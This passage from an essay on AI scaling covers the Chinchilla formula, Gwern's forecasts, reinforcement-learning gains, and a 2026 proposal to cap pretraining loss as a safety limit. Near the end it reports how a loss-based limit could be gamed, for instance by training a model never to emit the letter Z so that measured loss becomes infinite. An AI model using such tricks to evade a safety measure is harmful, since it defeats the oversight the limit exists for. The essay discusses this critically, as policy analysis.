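$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

As before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is DeepMind's estimate of the randomness in text that no model can remove. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. The table applies the formula to GPT-3. The losses are in nats per token on DeepMind's text, so they don't match the ones OpenAI reported.

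| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.96 |
| Same loss, 20 tokens per parameter | 32 billion | 650 billion | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Same size, 20 tokens per parameter | 175 billion | 3.5 trillion | 12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.88 |

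By this formula, GPT-3's shortage of training text added four times as much to its loss as its limited size did. OpenAI could have reached the same loss with two-fifths of the compute and a model less than a fifth as large.

A forecast of "10 trillion parameters" became ambiguous, because a model of that size needed about 250 times GPT-3's compute under Kaplan and colleagues' rule but about 38,000 times GPT-3's compute under the new one. The new rule also required 200 trillion tokens of text, and Epoch AI has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. Finnveden had also relied on Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, and later redrew his graph with the new ones.

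Training on about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, but companies also pay every time someone uses the model, and smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By then, a model's size was a very poor guide to how good it was.

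### Gwern's forecasts for 2022 to 2024

In his 2022 retrospective, Gwern concluded from Chinchilla that parameter counts would stop rising, and that Google's PaLM would remain the largest model that uses all its parameters on every token. PaLM has kept that position among models whose size is public. He was also right to expect video to be the next medium that AI would learn to generate, and to name mathematics as a possible surprise.

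A third party evaluated the forecasts in October 2024, and Gwern has since added his own verdicts. He calls the forecast about frightened companies his most important mistake, and he marks several others as unproven or unused. He had expected the largest vision models to become hard to fool with doctored images, but researchers mostly dropped the subject. He had also expected models to keep learning after training without any special technique. He still thinks the evidence favours this, but nobody uses it in practice.

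He did not say whether his prediction of "no major progress" in self-driving cars had held up. It looks clearly wrong, since by August 2024 Waymo was giving more than 100,000 paid driverless rides a week.

### Had pretraining run out?

Gwern had allowed that scaling might disappoint by 2024, and in November of that year several news organisations reported that it had. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar reports about other laboratories.

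OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. In a conversation excerpted in the online notes *GPT 4.5*, members of the team said that each whole number in a GPT name stood for a hundredfold increase, so half a number is about tenfold. Part of the disappointment arose because people were comparing a tenfold step with a hundredfold one.

Ilya Sutskever gave the pessimists their best quotations. When accepting his award in December 2024, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI was now back in an "age of research", this time with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. His doubts carry some weight because few people had done more to persuade the field to scale. But he also had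 an interest in a return to research, since his new company had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google.

### Reinforcement learning as a second kind of scaling

By then AI companies had found another use for their compute. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and the steps in successful attempts become more likely. On a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI's charts showed accuracy rising steadily each time the company multiplied the compute, whether it used the compute for more reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning.

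The Chinese company DeepSeek published a cleaner experiment in January 2025, in which it trained a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew longer even though no one had asked for longer answers.

Text-prediction loss doesn't reflect these gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined index of capability and o3 scored 149.

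It's less clear whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out ones that pretraining already produced. Nostalgebraist argued in 2021 that prompts badly underestimate what a model can do, and that a reward would reveal more. Yang Yue and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given one attempt, but the plain pretrained models solved as many problems or more when given hundreds. This suggests that reinforcement learning had mostly made good answers more frequent, which fits the pretraining thesis. But these were small models with fairly little reinforcement learning, and nobody thinks a pretrained model would prove a famous conjecture in a few hundred tries.

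Progress then sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of this on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, reports that this length doubled every seven months in METR's older estimate and about every three and a half months among recent models. That is a tenfold increase a year instead of a threefold one, though the post says the change could be partly an artefact.

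### Amodei's reply

In February 2026, Patel pointed out to Dario Amodei that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law, and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei answered that it was the one in his old "Big Blob of Compute" document, whose list of training objectives included reaching a goal as well as predicting text. He said Anthropic was seeing the same steady gains from reinforcement learning, on many kinds of task, as it had from pretraining.

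He also expected reinforcement learning to generalise once it was trained on a wider range of tasks, just as GPT models had when trained on a wider range of text. GPT-1 had trained mostly on fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and began to handle things it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly inferring the trend. Reinforcement learning had begun with mathematics contests and was now moving to code and many other tasks.

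One objection to the scaling hypothesis is that it can't fail if its supporters extend it to every new method that works. In 2020 the argument on LessWrong was about bigger text predictors. "Scale" came to include reinforcement learning when that produced the next large gains, and then the time a model spends thinking. Amodei has a fair answer, since OpenAI was scaling reinforcement learning on Dota 2 when he wrote the document. The objection is stronger against Gwern's claim that no further basic invention is needed, because whether o1 contained one depends on what counts as basic.

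Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a related criticism in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. They accept that experiments could refute the claim that error falls as a power law of compute. But they argue that nothing could refute the claim that new abilities emerge as error falls, because nobody specifies which abilities will emerge or when. Most of the forecasts made in 2020 have this problem. The WinoGrande forecast, one of the least interesting, was an exception.

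Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to wars and other disruptions, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. His concern was that models might master every task a program can grade but transfer only part of that ability to these, though he said they were already transferring a good deal.

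### Sutton and the trillions of words

Rich Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* people often quote in support of scaling, is skeptical of large language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that they imitate what people say without having goals of their own or learning from the consequences of their actions. He also wasn't sure they were an example of his lesson. They depend on enormous amounts of both computation and human knowledge, and in his history of the field, methods that relied on human knowledge eventually lost.

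Patel put a version of this to Amodei, though he said it might not be exactly Sutton's view. In his version, if a model had the core of human learning, companies wouldn't have to build special practice environments to teach it Excel or a web browser. The need for these environments suggests that the companies are scaling the wrong thing.

Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general ability, not to cover every skill. But he called the difference in learning efficiency between people and models "a genuine puzzle". A child hears or reads something like 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much text. He suggested that pretraining is partly like a person's learning and partly like evolution, since language models start as random numbers, without the extensive structure that human brains start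 with. Once trained, models learn quickly from the material in their context window, up to about a million tokens.

The comparison with evolution helps only up to a point, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes and GPT-3's parameters take up several hundred times that. Evolution can't have passed down anything like the detailed knowledge in a language model, but it could have passed down a very good way of learning, which is roughly what Sutton thinks the models lack. Amodei guessed that the puzzle would not matter in practice, and he has been right so far where training data is plentiful.

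### Where the models stood in late 2026

Mathematics is the most striking case because computers can check a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the models' abstract reasoning would achieve little.

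Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between verifiable tasks and open-ended ones. Half of Amodei's own doubt concerned this gap. One would expect such a gap if reinforcement learning works best where a program can mark the answers. It would count against Amodei only if it persisted as companies trained on a wider range of tasks, and ten months is too short to tell.

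### Loss as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), based a safety proposal on the pretraining thesis in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that most methods in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He proposed that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, agree on common limits, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits of this sort a week later.

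Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on the company's private code, which the models had not trained on. Team members quoted in *GPT 4.5* had already joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on that code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures in nats per token. The middle column converts each figure into the typical probability the model gives the correct next token.

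| Loss | Typical probability | What Pachocki links with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | further transformative abilities, which he expects |

Between GPT-3.5 and the model that did new mathematics, the typical probability rose by only ten percentage points. Gwern had argued in 2020 that the last small reductions in loss would bring the largest gains in reasoning, and these figures seem to fit his prediction. They can't prove it, because the later models also had far more reinforcement learning. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also cautions that average loss falls smoothly while scores on particular tasks may rise, level off or get worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

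The same figures are relevant to the argument about whether pretraining had stalled. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as proof that it hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from a dip for the larger GPT-4.5, and then dropped sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured a fall of 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate and less than six months at the later one.

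The reports of late 2024 were roughly right about OpenAI at the time, but people who concluded that pretraining was finished were wrong. Some of the flat stretch may not be real. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict, which could hide progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that measurement had produced the curve's shape, and OpenAI admits that its test text is small.

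The graph also doesn't show whether scale caused the later drop, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against compute. The drop supports the strong scaling hypothesis if OpenAI simply trained larger models for longer. But if its researchers found better methods, the drop supports Sutskever's view that AI has entered an age of research at least as well.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. According to Lorica's summary of the post, a limit on pretraining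 would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and give them time to find better ways to train models.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, raise a different problem, that companies could game the measure. For example, a company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its measured loss would be infinite even though it was nearly as capable as before. An auditor would catch this but might miss a subtler trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also worry about a new kind of overhang, in which companies keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds and use them all at once when it lifts. They still favour the proposal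 because they think even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much AI progress would continue under a limit on loss. He compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models predicted text equally well. The newer ones were more capable, and at a fixed loss, capability had risen about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov doubts anyone can assume, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, and better text prediction accounts for only about half of the recent gains.
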